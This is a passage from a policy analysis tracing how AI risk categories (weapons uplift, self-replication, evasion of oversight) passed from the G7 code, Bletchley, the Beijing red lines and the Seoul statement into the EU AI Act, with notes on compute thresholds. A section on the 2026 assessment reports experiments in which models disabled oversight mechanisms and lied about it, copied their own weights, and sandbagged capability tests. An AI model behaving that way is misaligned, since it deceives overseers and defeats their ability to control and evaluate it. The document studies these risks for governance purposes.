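The recital's reference to misuse and control is in neither of the earlier lists. It comes from the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which 28 countries and the EU agreed at the summit on 1 and 2 November. The declaration warns of "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and the recital contains this 14-word phrase verbatim. The UK Government's press release about the summit has different wording after "control", so the recital's drafters must have worked from the declaration or from something that quoted it in full.

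The phrase "unintended issues of control" is the closest the recital comes to evasion of oversight. The companies' list and the G7's both include weapons and replication, but neither mentions a model that hides from its overseers or resists correction. CBRN uplift and autonomous replication therefore reached the recital through the companies' list, while evasion of oversight reached it only through this diplomatic phrase, which does not name it. The phrase could describe a model that deceives its testers, but also a customer-service chatbot that keeps offering refunds. This vagueness probably helped the United States and China accept the same declaration, but it is much less useful to a company deciding what to test.

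### When the list entered the AI Act

The Council's negotiating papers narrow the date to about a week. On 28 November 2023 the Spanish government, which then chaired the Council, sent the other member states' representatives a compromise text on general-purpose models. This text, contained in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), defines systemic risk but does not list weapons, replication or the other items. It does use the phrase "international approaches", where it requires providers of the riskiest models to help prepare codes of practice.

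The list appears in the European Commission's *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), a leaked document dated 6 December. It probably entered the Act in the eight days before that, although an earlier, unpublished draft may have contained it. Over the same eight days, the negotiators also cut the amount of training computation at which the law presumes a model to be among the most capable, from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

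The December document is a leak, so its authenticity needs checking. Reuters' *EU's AI Act could exclude open-source models from regulation* (2023) reported on 7 December, while the talks were still going on, that the agency had seen a compromise proposal. A week later, Open Future quoted passages from a text that several media outlets had published. Those passages match the leaked document almost word for word, including the missing space in "and(d)". The same kind of textual match that links the recital to the G7 therefore also supports the leak's authenticity.

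The draft is closer to the G7 code than the final recital is. It uses the G7's verb in "devote attention", which later became "pay attention". It also contains a stray "such" in "international approaches such have so far identified". The word may be left over from "such as" followed by the names of the G7 code and the Bletchley Declaration, which would mean someone removed the references on purpose. No published draft confirms this guess, which rests on one word.

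The leaked draft already lacked the comma and the "which". *Five takeaways on general purpose AI from the leaked AI Act* (Frank and von Imhoff, 2024) described the wording as still "under construction" after the political agreement of 9 December. According to European Sources Online, the legislators signed the Act on 13 June 2024 and published it on 12 July. In those seven months someone deleted the stray "such" and corrected an "it's" to "its", but did not fix the other two errors. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (European Union, 2026), but in October 2026 the European Commission's online copy of the recital still had both errors.

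### Who proposed it

The Commission is the most likely source. In November, members of the European Parliament walked out of a meeting because governments wanted to exempt foundation models (roughly, what the Act calls general-purpose models) from regulation, according to *EU reaches deal on world's first comprehensive AI regulation* by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. France, Germany and Italy preferred codes of conduct to binding rules, while Spain wanted stricter rules for the most powerful models. The negotiators reached a provisional agreement in a 22-hour session on 6 and 7 December. Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions, Europe's co-legislators are pulling out* described the agreement as close to a proposal the Commission had made to bring the two sides together.

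The header of the leaked document fits this account, since it marks changes from "Commission compromise proposal v2". The document was therefore based on a Commission text, but that does not prove that a Commission official added the list. *The EU's AI Act* (2023), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, mentions numerous proposals and compromises on these models during the negotiations. The Spanish chair, another government or a member of Parliament could have suggested the paragraph, and the Commission could have accepted it.

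Comparing the texts can't show why the drafters copied the G7 either. They may have been short of time, or wanted the EU's list to match other countries' lists. They may also have chosen wording that France, Germany and Italy would find hard to reject, having accepted it as G7 members five weeks earlier. Any of these motives would have produced the same paragraph, so choosing between them would require meeting minutes, emails or interviews with the people involved. The texts do show that wording from the companies' commitments reached an EU law, but not whether any company asked for this, or whether a company or a White House official wrote the original list.

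*AI Safety* (Deepak P., 2024) goes further, arguing that enthusiasm for "AI safety", led by governments and corporations, had begun to turn the AI Act away from less visible harms, such as software that rejects job applicants for reasons linked to race or gender. Its main evidence is that a European Parliament press release of December 2023 referred to ensuring that AI is "safe", whereas the 2021 draft had mostly referred to the safety of people. One press release is weak evidence. The recital is better evidence of outside influence because its wording is visibly borrowed, but it fits poorly with the claim that the Act was turning away from less visible harms. The drafters kept discrimination, privacy and disinformation alongside weapons and replication, and gave those first three more room than the companies' list does.

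### Borrowing as a drafting choice

Borrowing made sense for negotiators in December 2023. The Council of the European Union's note lists twelve topics for the same round of talks, and general-purpose models were only one of them. Debating which dangers to name could have taken time that the negotiators needed for the duties themselves. A shared list also helps companies. A developer that already tests its models for the risks in the G7 code can reuse much of that work in Europe, and engineers in several countries do not have to satisfy slightly different definitions of the same danger.

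The drawback is that nobody may have checked whether the wording suits a law. Vague wording did little harm in the White House list, which was a reminder to specialists who were free to decide what it meant. "Training other models" is harder to handle in a law, because a company's lawyers have to ask whether it covers a routine training run. Caveats also get lost. The White House document described the evaluation of models as "an open area of scientific inquiry", and the recital has nothing similar.

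A more serious objection is that companies helped shape the original list, though this is easy to overstate. Companies that make voluntary promises can leave out whatever they would find awkward, and a legislator who copies their list copies the omissions too. The companies' list omits evasion of oversight, for whatever reason, and the recital's drafters filled that gap only with the loose phrase from Bletchley. But the companies did promise to look for self-replication when the evidence for it was very weak, which they would be unlikely to do if they wanted an easy list. They also said they intended their promises to last only until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, so they expected a law to cover this ground. The objection does not apply to nuclear risk, critical infrastructure, privacy and democratic values, which governments added later.

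The borrowing is easier to defend because the list is only in a recital and the drafters presented it as incomplete. It would have been a mistake to copy the same words, without a much closer reading, into an article that carries fines. Even for a recital, the drafters would have caught the missing "which" if they had spent an hour comparing the draft with the G7 code. Asking someone who tests models what "training other models" was supposed to cover would not have taken much longer.

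Naming the sources would also have helped, because a reader puzzled by "the ways in vulnerability discovery" would have known where to find the rest of the sentence. The G7 calls its code a "living document" that it will review and update, so the drafters may have worried about tying the law to a text that could change, but they could have avoided this by giving the code's date.

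## Agreeing new wording: from scientists' statements to the Seoul Ministerial Statement

The drafters of Recital 110 copied most of their list, but the ministers who met in Seoul in May 2024 negotiated their own wording, which 27 governments and the EU all had to accept. Vague wording can be justified in such a text, because it may be the only wording that people with different views of the evidence will sign. The ministers could draw on two recent attempts to record what scientists agreed on: a statement from a meeting in Beijing in March and a report published shortly before the summit.

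### The Beijing statement

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are meetings of scientists and governance experts, mostly from China and Western countries. At the second meeting, on 10 and 11 March 2024, the participants agreed on five "red lines" that no AI system should cross and set them out in the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They wrote that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without "explicit human approval and assistance", and that copying includes building a new system of similar or greater ability. They also wrote that no system should "substantially increase the ability of actors" to design weapons of mass destruction or to violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions. Other red lines cover power-seeking and cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm.

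The red line on deception protects the other red lines. A system crosses it if it can consistently make its designers or regulators misjudge its "likelihood or capability" of crossing another.

Most of the red lines concern what a system can do, which makes them strict. A developer would have to show that a model cannot replicate, which is much harder than showing that it has not done so yet. The signatories put this burden on developers and suggested meeting it through rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs.

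AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, counted 24 signatories. They included the Turing Award winners Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, as well as Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs. People from the Chinese developers Zhipu AI and ByteDance also signed, though this did not bind the companies. The list shows that prominent experts from rival countries could agree on specific prohibitions. It is weaker evidence of what scientists in general think, because people who accept an invitation to an AI safety meeting probably worry about the subject more than most, and a statement of this kind does not record dissent.

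On the second day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials. According to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the officials "expressed enthusiasm", though organisers tend to report favourable reactions.

### The interim scientific report

The governments at Bletchley Park had commissioned the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), which summarised the research on general-purpose AI with the help of 75 experts. Thirty countries, the EU and the UN nominated its advisory panel. Bengio kept companies out of the drafting to avoid conflicts of interest, and the report recommended no policies. Its writers had to judge how strong the evidence was that AI could do the things the Beijing signatories had said it never should.

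The scientists found no clear evidence in the few available studies that models helped malicious actors obtain biological pathogens more easily than the internet did, and nobody had tested whether models helped these actors with practical laboratory work. The scientists added in a footnote that it was hard to say at what point better access to information would become dangerous. They did not assess chemical, radiological or nuclear risks because there was too little research.

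Experts were more divided on loss of control, which the writers described as a future in which society can no longer meaningfully constrain advanced AI agents, even when they are clearly causing harm. Experts broadly agreed that the systems of the time posed no significant risk of this kind. For later systems, some thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it improbable but serious enough to deserve attention. The writers considered this dispute hard to resolve because researchers had no agreed method for estimating how likely loss of control was.

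Part of the dispute is about mathematical work supporting OpenAI's 2023 argument that a capable planner has reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown. Most of this work assumes a random goal, but developers have considerable influence over what their models pursue. Even if 90 per cent of possible goals favoured resisting shutdown, the risk could be small if developers reliably trained models towards the other 10 per cent. But resistance could be close to certain if ordinary commercial goals were among the 90 per cent. The mathematics alone can't show which case is closer to the truth.

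Bengio's interim report covered replication only briefly. It listed replication, persuasion and the exploitation of software flaws among the capabilities that would disproportionately raise the risk of losing control, and described them as limited at the time. It also pointed out that computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet, so an AI system that nobody can recall is not necessarily a catastrophe.

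A page near the end, headed "Differing views", let panel members register objections that remained after the drafting. Only Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, did so. He thought the tone was excessively negative and wanted more on human rights and on AI's effects on education and democracy. The page leaves out the much larger dispute about loss of control, which is in the main text because the writers treated it as part of the state of the science.

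### Weapons in the ministers' statement

At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May, the leaders of ten countries and the EU issued the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), and 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The ministers' statement followed on 22 May, with more participants than the leaders' text. Its paragraphs 1.2 to 1.4 deal with the risk categories, and the table compares them with what the scientists had written that spring.

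| Subject | Beijing statement | Interim report | Ministers' statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Weapons of mass destruction, and breaches of the biological and chemical conventions | Biological only | "chemical or biological weapons", and "their means of delivery" |
| Who receives the help | "actors" | "malicious actors" | "non-state actors" |
| How much help counts | "substantially increase the ability" | More than the internet gives | "meaningfully assist" |
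| Replication | A red line of its own | One capability that would raise the risk of loss of control | A way of evading oversight |
| Deception | A red line of its own | A behaviour seen in case studies | A way of evading oversight |
| Kind of claim | What no system should do | What the evidence supports | What could pose severe risks |

In paragraph 1.3 of the AI Seoul Summit statement, the ministers recognised that severe risks "could be posed" by a model's "potential" capability to help with weapons. The interim report had found no clear evidence of biological uplift but had not ruled it out. Governments that disagreed about how likely the harm was could still accept "could" and "potential", because neither word required them to believe that any existing model was dangerous. But this wording also means that no test result could prove the sentence wrong.

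The phrase "meaningfully assist" excludes trivial help, such as converting ounces to grams, but the ministers did not specify how much help is too much or what to compare it with. The Beijing wording, "increase the ability", at least implies a comparison with what the person could do otherwise. "Assist" does not, so readers must infer the baseline from "meaningfully". An evaluator might take it to mean any real improvement over what a person could find on the internet, or only an improvement large enough to turn failure into success. A model that saved a trained chemist two days of reading would meet the broader interpretation but probably not the narrower one.

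The term "non-state actors" excludes governments' own weapons programmes but is otherwise broad. It includes, for example, a trained microbiologist with a private grievance, so the paragraph covers help to experts as well as to the novices whom many of the later studies recruited.

The ministers also left out radiological and nuclear weapons, which the G7 code had included, and gave no reason. The interim report does not explain this choice, because it had not assessed chemical weapons either, and a list based on its findings would have included only biological weapons. Arms control law is a better explanation. The same paragraph of the ministers' statement cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention and UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires states to keep weapons of mass destruction and their "means of delivery" from non-state actors.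 But the resolution also covers nuclear weapons, so it explains the paragraph's wording better than it explains the omission.

The Seoul Ministerial Statement covers the "development, production, acquisition or use" of weapons, which includes helping someone buy a finished weapon. A missing comma in Recital 110 makes it unclear whether the recital covers this too.

In paragraph 1.2, the ministers wanted to identify the point at which a risk would be severe "without appropriate mitigations", which means judging the model before safeguards are applied. A model that crosses such a threshold needs safeguards, but it does not have to be kept off the market. The ministers also listed existing safeguards among the things an assessor may consider, so an assessor has to estimate separately the danger without safeguards and the danger that remains with them.

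### Oversight and replication in the ministers' statement

In paragraph 1.4, the ministers addressed a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". Their examples were circumventing safeguards, manipulation and deception, and autonomous replication and adaptation "conducted without explicit human approval or permission".

Because of the "or", either a capability or a propensity is enough. The paragraph therefore covers a model that could deceive its testers but never does, as well as one that keeps trying and failing. The UK government's press release from the same day, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, refers to a "potential frontier AI capability" to evade oversight but does not mention propensity.

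The ministers' paragraph treats replication as a form of evasion, which neither the Beijing signatories nor the interim report had done, and this leaves its scope slightly unclear. Suppose a model copies itself to a second server without permission while engineers watch in the logs. It has replicated without approval but has not obviously evaded anyone. On a strict reading, the paragraph covers copying only when a model uses it to escape oversight. But giving or refusing approval is part of overseeing a model, so the paragraph can also be read to count any unapproved copying as evasion. This broader reading is more natural, since the ministers would otherwise have had little reason to add the words about approval.

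The phrase "loss of control" does not appear in the statement, although the interim report used it as the heading for these dangers. "Evading oversight" describes behaviour that someone could test for. A government could accept that wording without taking a side on whether society might lose control of AI, the question that most divided the experts. That may be why the drafters chose it, though no published draft shows whether they considered "loss of control".

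The ministers also noted "the importance of gathering further empirical data" about models with highly advanced agentic capabilities, meaning models that can plan and act for themselves. In the same sentence they acknowledged "the necessity of preventing" misuse and misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend). A sceptical government could cite the request for data as an admission that the case was unproven, but could not easily use it as a reason to do nothing. The paragraph on weapons makes no such request, although the evidence there was mixed too.

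These hedges are hard to keep in a short summary. MLex (2024), a regulatory news service, told its subscribers that "severe risk" includes models developing ways to evade human oversight. The ministers had said only that severe risks could arise from a model's potential ability or tendency to evade oversight.

### Whether the wording came from Beijing

The ministers' qualification, "without explicit human approval or permission", resembles the one the scientists had agreed on ten weeks earlier, "without explicit human approval and assistance".

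The endings differ in substance, because the scientists wanted models to be unable to replicate alone, while the ministers were concerned with whether anyone had allowed it. For example, a company might let a model start extra copies of itself whenever customer demand rises. An engineer approved this in advance but takes no part in the copying. The model crosses the Beijing line because it can copy itself without human assistance, but it falls outside the ministers' wording because it has permission.

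Four matching words are far weaker evidence of borrowing than the 31-word run that connects Recital 110 to the G7 code. Anyone who wanted to exclude authorised copying might write "without human approval", and "explicit" is a common addition in official prose. The texts are also similar in that the scientists referred to a system's "likelihood or capability" and the ministers to its "capability or propensity". But in 2023 researchers were already distinguishing what models can do from what they tend to do, so the ministers' drafters did not need the Beijing statement to make that distinction.

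Other parts of the sentence probably came from elsewhere. "Autonomous replication and adaptation" is the evaluators' term, whereas the Beijing signatories wrote of systems that "copy or improve" themselves. The phrase "evasion of human control or oversight" had already appeared in the American executive order of October 2023.

The people involved make some influence more plausible than the wording alone does. Yao signed in Beijing, according to the organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, and was also a senior adviser on the interim report that Bengio chaired. AI Safety in China reported that unnamed British government officials also signed, and the UK co-chaired the Seoul summit. At the summit, the chief executive of Concordia AI urged governments to agree on international red lines.

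The drafters of paragraph 1.4 probably knew of the Beijing statement, which was publicly known, and may have taken the phrase from it. But none of this shows that they used it when drafting, and the ministers mentioned the interim report by name but not the Beijing statement. A stronger claim would need a dated draft or an account from someone who was present at the drafting.

The groups of scientists behind the Beijing statement and the interim report overlap, so the two documents are not fully independent endorsements of a risk. The lists from the White House and the G7 are not fully independent of each other either.

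### China's absence

China did not join the ministers' statement, according to MLex, though its representatives took part in the session and the UK government said it looked forward to "continued engagement" with them. Agreement among scientists extended further than agreement among governments, since a Chinese expert sat on the interim report's advisory panel and Chinese scientists had signed red lines stricter than anything the ministers adopted.

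China's reasons are unclear. That spring, AI Safety in China had noted that a Chinese vice-minister left the Bletchley Declaration out of a speech on AI governance, and suggested that the omission might reflect a preference for UN-led forums. China had co-sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution on AI in March, which fits that explanation. But it had also accepted the Bletchley Declaration, which was not a UN text, so a preference for the UN can't be the only reason. The ministers' more specific wording may also have mattered.

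### The scientific assessment by 2026

The ministers had looked forward to a full scientific report before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) came out that January. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) updated the assessment with evidence from before December 2025.

The evidence on weapons had grown by then. In one study, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94 per cent of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. Older uplift studies had found small effects or none, but Bengio and colleagues cited a newer one in which models without safeguards gave substantial help with tasks that stood in for acquiring a biological weapon. They were still waiting for a study that the Frontier Model Forum had helped to fund. It was almost certainly the laboratory trial that found, after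 their report came out, that novices with models did no better on the core tasks than novices without them.

Their chapter covers biological and chemical risks, the same pair as in the ministers' statement. Almost two years after that statement, evaluators had still given chemical risks less attention than biological ones.

The ministers wrote about "frontier" models, so their wording may also miss the many AI tools for designing proteins and other molecules that are small and specialised. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey that found safeguards in only 3 per cent of 375 biological AI tools. If a chatbot can operate such a tool for an untrained user, it is not obvious whether an assessor should test the chatbot or the tool.

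The scientists in the Dialogues made a firmer claim at a meeting in London in April 2026. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) summarises their statement as saying that AI's improving abilities in tasks such as pathogen design were lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse. This claim is about what is already happening, so evidence can count against it, unlike the Beijing signatories' statement of what AI should not do. The laboratory trial does not settle the claim, because the trial tested practical work and the claim's main example is design.

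Experts still disagreed about how likely loss of control was, but they could now draw on experiments. In one, researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. In at least one laboratory study, researchers presented a model with files described as its own code and weights, and the model copied them to a new server. Some models scored lower on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions.

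Bengio and colleagues nevertheless judged that the models of 2025 lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control, and that they usually failed in basic ways or got caught when they behaved like this. Developers have released much more capable models since.

Unlike the ministers, they list evading oversight and autonomous replication as separate capabilities, and they treat loss of control as requiring sufficient capability, a propensity to use it harmfully, and a deployment that gives the model the opportunity. A model with the capability but no propensity to use it harmfully would fall within paragraph 1.4 but not meet these conditions. The ministers' broader wording is defensible as a guide to what to test, because testing should begin before every condition for a disaster is in place, but it would be a poor definition of the disaster itself.

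### The thresholds promised for Paris

The ministers' most concrete promise is in paragraph W3 of the statement. They planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify thresholds at which the risk from frontier models would be severe, and to define the capabilities that could pose such risks. They would do this "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. The UK government described this as countries "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". The text commits them to less, since they could have satisfied it by circulating a proposal that nobody adopted.

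The task was difficult partly because the ministers wanted both risk thresholds and definitions of dangerous capabilities. A capability threshold describes what a model can do, such as raising novices' success rate on a laboratory exercise by a certain amount. A risk threshold describes how much danger society is prepared to accept. To connect them, someone has to estimate how many people would attempt an attack:

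expected extra attacks per year = attempts per year × increase in each attempt's chance of success

If 10 groups a year tried, and a model raised each group's chance of success from 1 to 2 per cent, it would add an average of one attack every ten years. With 100 groups trying, the same model would add one attack a year. The model might also encourage more groups to try. Evaluators can use harmless exercises to measure roughly how much a model raises the chance of success, but they have very little idea how many attempts there would be. Ministers would then have had to agree on how many extra attacks were too many, which is a political question that can't be settled by evaluation.

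Under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, each of the 16 signatory companies had to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit unless it had already done so. This document explains how a company will measure and manage the risks of its most advanced models. The signatories came from the United States, China, the Middle East and Europe, although China did not join the ministers' statement. Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, said that companies would set thresholds "beyond which they won't release their models", while countries would work out "where risks become severe".

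Several companies had published frameworks by the time of the Paris summit, but the governments there did not agree on thresholds. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign even the summit's general declaration, which dealt largely with access to AI, sustainability and the future of work. Both had made the promise in Seoul less than nine months earlier, and the United Kingdom had co-chaired the Seoul summit.

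Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025. The count shows that the practice had spread, but not how many of the 16 signatories met the deadline, because it covers the whole year and includes revisions of older documents.

Each company also set its own thresholds. In 2025 OpenAI classed a model as "High capability" if it could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm". Anthropic linked its safeguards to a scale of AI Safety Levels. Google DeepMind used Critical Capability Levels and an early-warning alert. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think was its first model to trigger that alert for chemical and biological risk. An outsider can't easily tell whether OpenAI's label and Google DeepMind's alert mark the same degree of danger. Thresholds that governments had agreed on would have given both companies a common point of comparison.

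The scientists in the Dialogues wanted thresholds to do more than allow comparison. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, produced at a meeting in Venice later in 2024, they called for developers to demonstrate to national authorities that their systems would not cross red lines such as those from Beijing. Under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, by contrast, a company could set its own thresholds and decide for itself whether its model had crossed them.

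The governments had still not agreed on thresholds as the India AI Impact Summit approached in February 2026. In a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, mentioned thresholds for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" commitments, in which a company promises what it will do if a model reaches a certain point. But he described global risk management frameworks as "still immature, with limited quantitative benchmarks". Agreed thresholds would have been such benchmarks, so he was effectively acknowledging that the work planned in Seoul remained unfinished 21 months later.

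Vaishnaw gave equal attention to fair access to computing power and data, which he described as essential for India and the Global South. That priority makes a summit in New Delhi less likely to focus on the exact point at which a model becomes too dangerous. Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management was still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some company practices into legal requirements.

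## Giving a category legal effect: systemic risk in the EU AI Act

The European Commission can fine a company for failing to check whether its AI model helps people make weapons, although the articles it would rely on refer only to "systemic risk". The Commission has to connect the dangers listed in Recital 110 to a fine through two definitions, a rule for classifying models and a set of duties.

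### From the definitions to a fine

Article 3(64) defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be specific to these capabilities and have a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from the models' reach or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, which includes companies that build products on a model.

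Weapons uplift fits this definition fairly well, since an attack would harm public health and security, and every product built on a model might give the same help. Replication fits less well, because a model that copies itself to rented servers isn't spreading through products that anyone supplies. A model that deceives its testers may not have harmed anyone yet, so the Commission would have to rely on the words "reasonably foreseeable".

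*Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, classifies a model as carrying systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities. The law presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The panel has 60 experts, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic news report on the Act's enforcement.

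Annex XIII sets out the criteria for designation. The list in Prighter's online copy, *Annex XIII*, begins with the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the training data, the computation and the kinds of input and output. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, also lists autonomy, scalability and reach. One measure of reach is 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Carey points out that the annex does not explain how to weigh the criteria against each other.

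*Article 52* of the AI Act requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks once its model has high-impact capabilities or it becomes known that the model will have them. A company planning a very large training run may therefore have to notify the Commission before the run ends. The notification has to show that the model has or will have these capabilities, but it need not mention weapons or any other danger.

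The company may argue in its notification that the model, "exceptionally", does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model stays in the systemic-risk class. A company whose model the Commission has designated under Annex XIII can ask for a reassessment after six months, but it must give new reasons.

Lawyers disagree about how much this exception changes. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient for systemic risk, because otherwise the law would cover an advanced model whose safeguards were nearly perfect. The exception supports this argument, since it would be pointless if capabilities alone were sufficient. But the company has to prove that its model qualifies for the exception, so in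 practice high-impact capabilities are enough unless it succeeds. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a legal commentary from Technology's Legal Edge, reports that the company must base its case on the model's capabilities, so good safeguards alone may not be enough.

Once a model is in the class, *Article 55* requires its provider to evaluate it, to assess and mitigate systemic risks "at Union level", to report serious incidents and to protect the model against cyberattacks. The duty to assess covers risks from a model's development, which matters for evasion and replication because a model could attempt either in its developer's laboratory. However, AGORA's *EU AI Act*, an unofficial copy of the articles, includes an exemption in Article 2(8) for research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A company that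 later sells the model probably can't use this exemption to leave the model's development out of the risk assessment. It is doubtful that the duty applies to a model that escapes during a test and never goes on sale.

The duty to report incidents has a similar gap. The Act defines a serious incident as one involving death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law. If a model copied itself to another company's server and engineers deleted the copy the next morning, the incident would not obviously meet this definition.

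Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider for breaking the Act's rules, withholding information or supplying misleading information, failing to take measures the Commission has requested, or refusing access to a model. It is much easier to prove that a provider withheld a document than that it assessed a risk badly. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and give it a chance to respond. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the Commission's first tool. The Commission can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which might cost the provider more than the fine.

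By October 2026 the Commission had asked more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, for information about safety and security, and was reviewing their replies. Arab48 notes that the requests do not imply that any of the companies had broken the law.

### Which provisions name the categories

| Provision | What it does | Wording on the three categories |
|---|---|---|
| Recital 110 | Describes systemic risks | CBRN risks, "self-replicating", "unintended issues of control" |
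| Article 3(64) and (65) | Defines high-impact capabilities and systemic risk | None, though it mentions public health and security |
| Article 51 | Classifies models | None |
| Annex XIII | Lists criteria for designation | "Biological sequences" as a kind of data; level of autonomy |
| Article 52 | Requires notification | None |
| Article 55 | Requires assessment and mitigation | None |
| Article 101 | Allows fines | None |

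Of these provisions, only the recital mentions weapons and replication, and none mentions evasion of oversight. The annex lists biological sequences and autonomy as possible signs of a model's capability, not as dangers. Elsewhere in the Act, Annex II mentions trafficking in nuclear materials, but in a list of crimes relevant to police use of live facial recognition.

In several judgments, the Court of Justice has limited the legal effect of recitals. In *Casa Fleischhandel* (1989) it held that a recital may help to interpret a rule but cannot itself be a rule. In *Nilsson* (1998) it held that nobody can rely on a preamble to depart from a law's actual provisions. In *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* (2005) it added that nobody can rely on a preamble to interpret those provisions in a way clearly contrary to their wording.

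Suppose a company trains a model above the threshold and never checks whether it helps people make biological weapons. To fine the company for breaching Article 55, the Commission would have to show that such help is a systemic risk, that the company failed to assess it, and that the failure was intentional or negligent. Recital 110 helps with the first point because "systemic risk" is open to interpretation and the recital shows what the legislators had in mind. It also makes negligence easier to show, since the company could hardly claim it had no warning.

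The company's lawyers would have one decent reply, that the legislators were reporting other people's concerns about weapons and replication without adopting them. The European Commission's copy of the recital first states that general-purpose models could pose systemic risks such as major accidents and serious consequences for public health. It mentions weapons and replication later, in a sentence about what "international approaches have so far identified". The argument would probably fail because that sentence begins with "In particular", which presents the list as examples of the risks already described.

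The Commission would find the same argument harder to win for evasion of oversight, where it could cite only the phrase "unintended issues of control" in Recital 110. The recital also can't extend the Act's definitions. If a small, specialised model were good at copying itself, a court could not treat it as a general-purpose model just because the recital mentions replication.

### Estimating training compute

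The presumption depends on a number that a company can estimate before it starts training. The standard approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where a token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The result is a total number of operations. Carey's article describes it as a number per second, which would measure the speed of a computer and not the size of a training run.

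Consider a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data:

6 × (1 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is 10 per cent below the threshold. But under *Recital 111*, in the European Commission's copy, training compute includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (text that another model produces for training). If these took another 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations, the total would be 1.05 × 10²⁵ and the presumption would apply. A company this close to the threshold therefore needs both the formula and careful records of all its training work.

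The formula can also be used to estimate the size of a training set from the training compute. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, a German trade article, quotes an estimate by the Austrian regulator RTR of about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Meta's Llama 3 model with 405 billion parameters. Dividing by 6 × 405 billion gives about 15.6 trillion training tokens, roughly as many as in the example.

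Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and for these the formula should include only the parameters in use. A model with 600 billion parameters that used 40 billion at a time would need 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations to train on the same 15 trillion tokens. Using all 600 billion in the formula would give 5.4 × 10²⁵, which is 15 times too high and would wrongly place the model above the threshold.

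None of these figures measures weapons uplift. The formula would give the same result for the 100-billion-parameter model if its developer had replaced the virology papers with an equal amount of other text. It also does not account for the model's safeguards, the tools it can use, or what a novice could have found without it. If the result is above 10²⁵, the provider probably has to investigate the model's risks, but a lower result does not show that the model is safe.

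### Compute, capability or harm

The drafters could have made the duties depend on training compute, the results of capability tests, or harm a model had already caused. Each criterion would have covered different models at different times.

Compute is easy to measure early, and the measurement doesn't depend on how the model behaves, whereas a model might deliberately do badly in a capability test. Hacker and colleagues criticise the Act's definition of systemic risk but accept that a numerical threshold can spare small companies disproportionate work, give everyone a clear rule and direct enforcement towards the most likely sources of danger.

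However, training compute can be a poor guide to capability, so the threshold may include models that are no longer especially advanced and miss others that are. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, told Out-Law, a legal news service, that large numbers of models were probably above the threshold, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek had shown that companies could reach frontier capabilities with less compute. Carey adds that developers may shift compute from training a model to running it, which could make it more capable without increasing its training compute. He also argues that a model below the threshold could create a systemic risk if someone built it into critical infrastructure.

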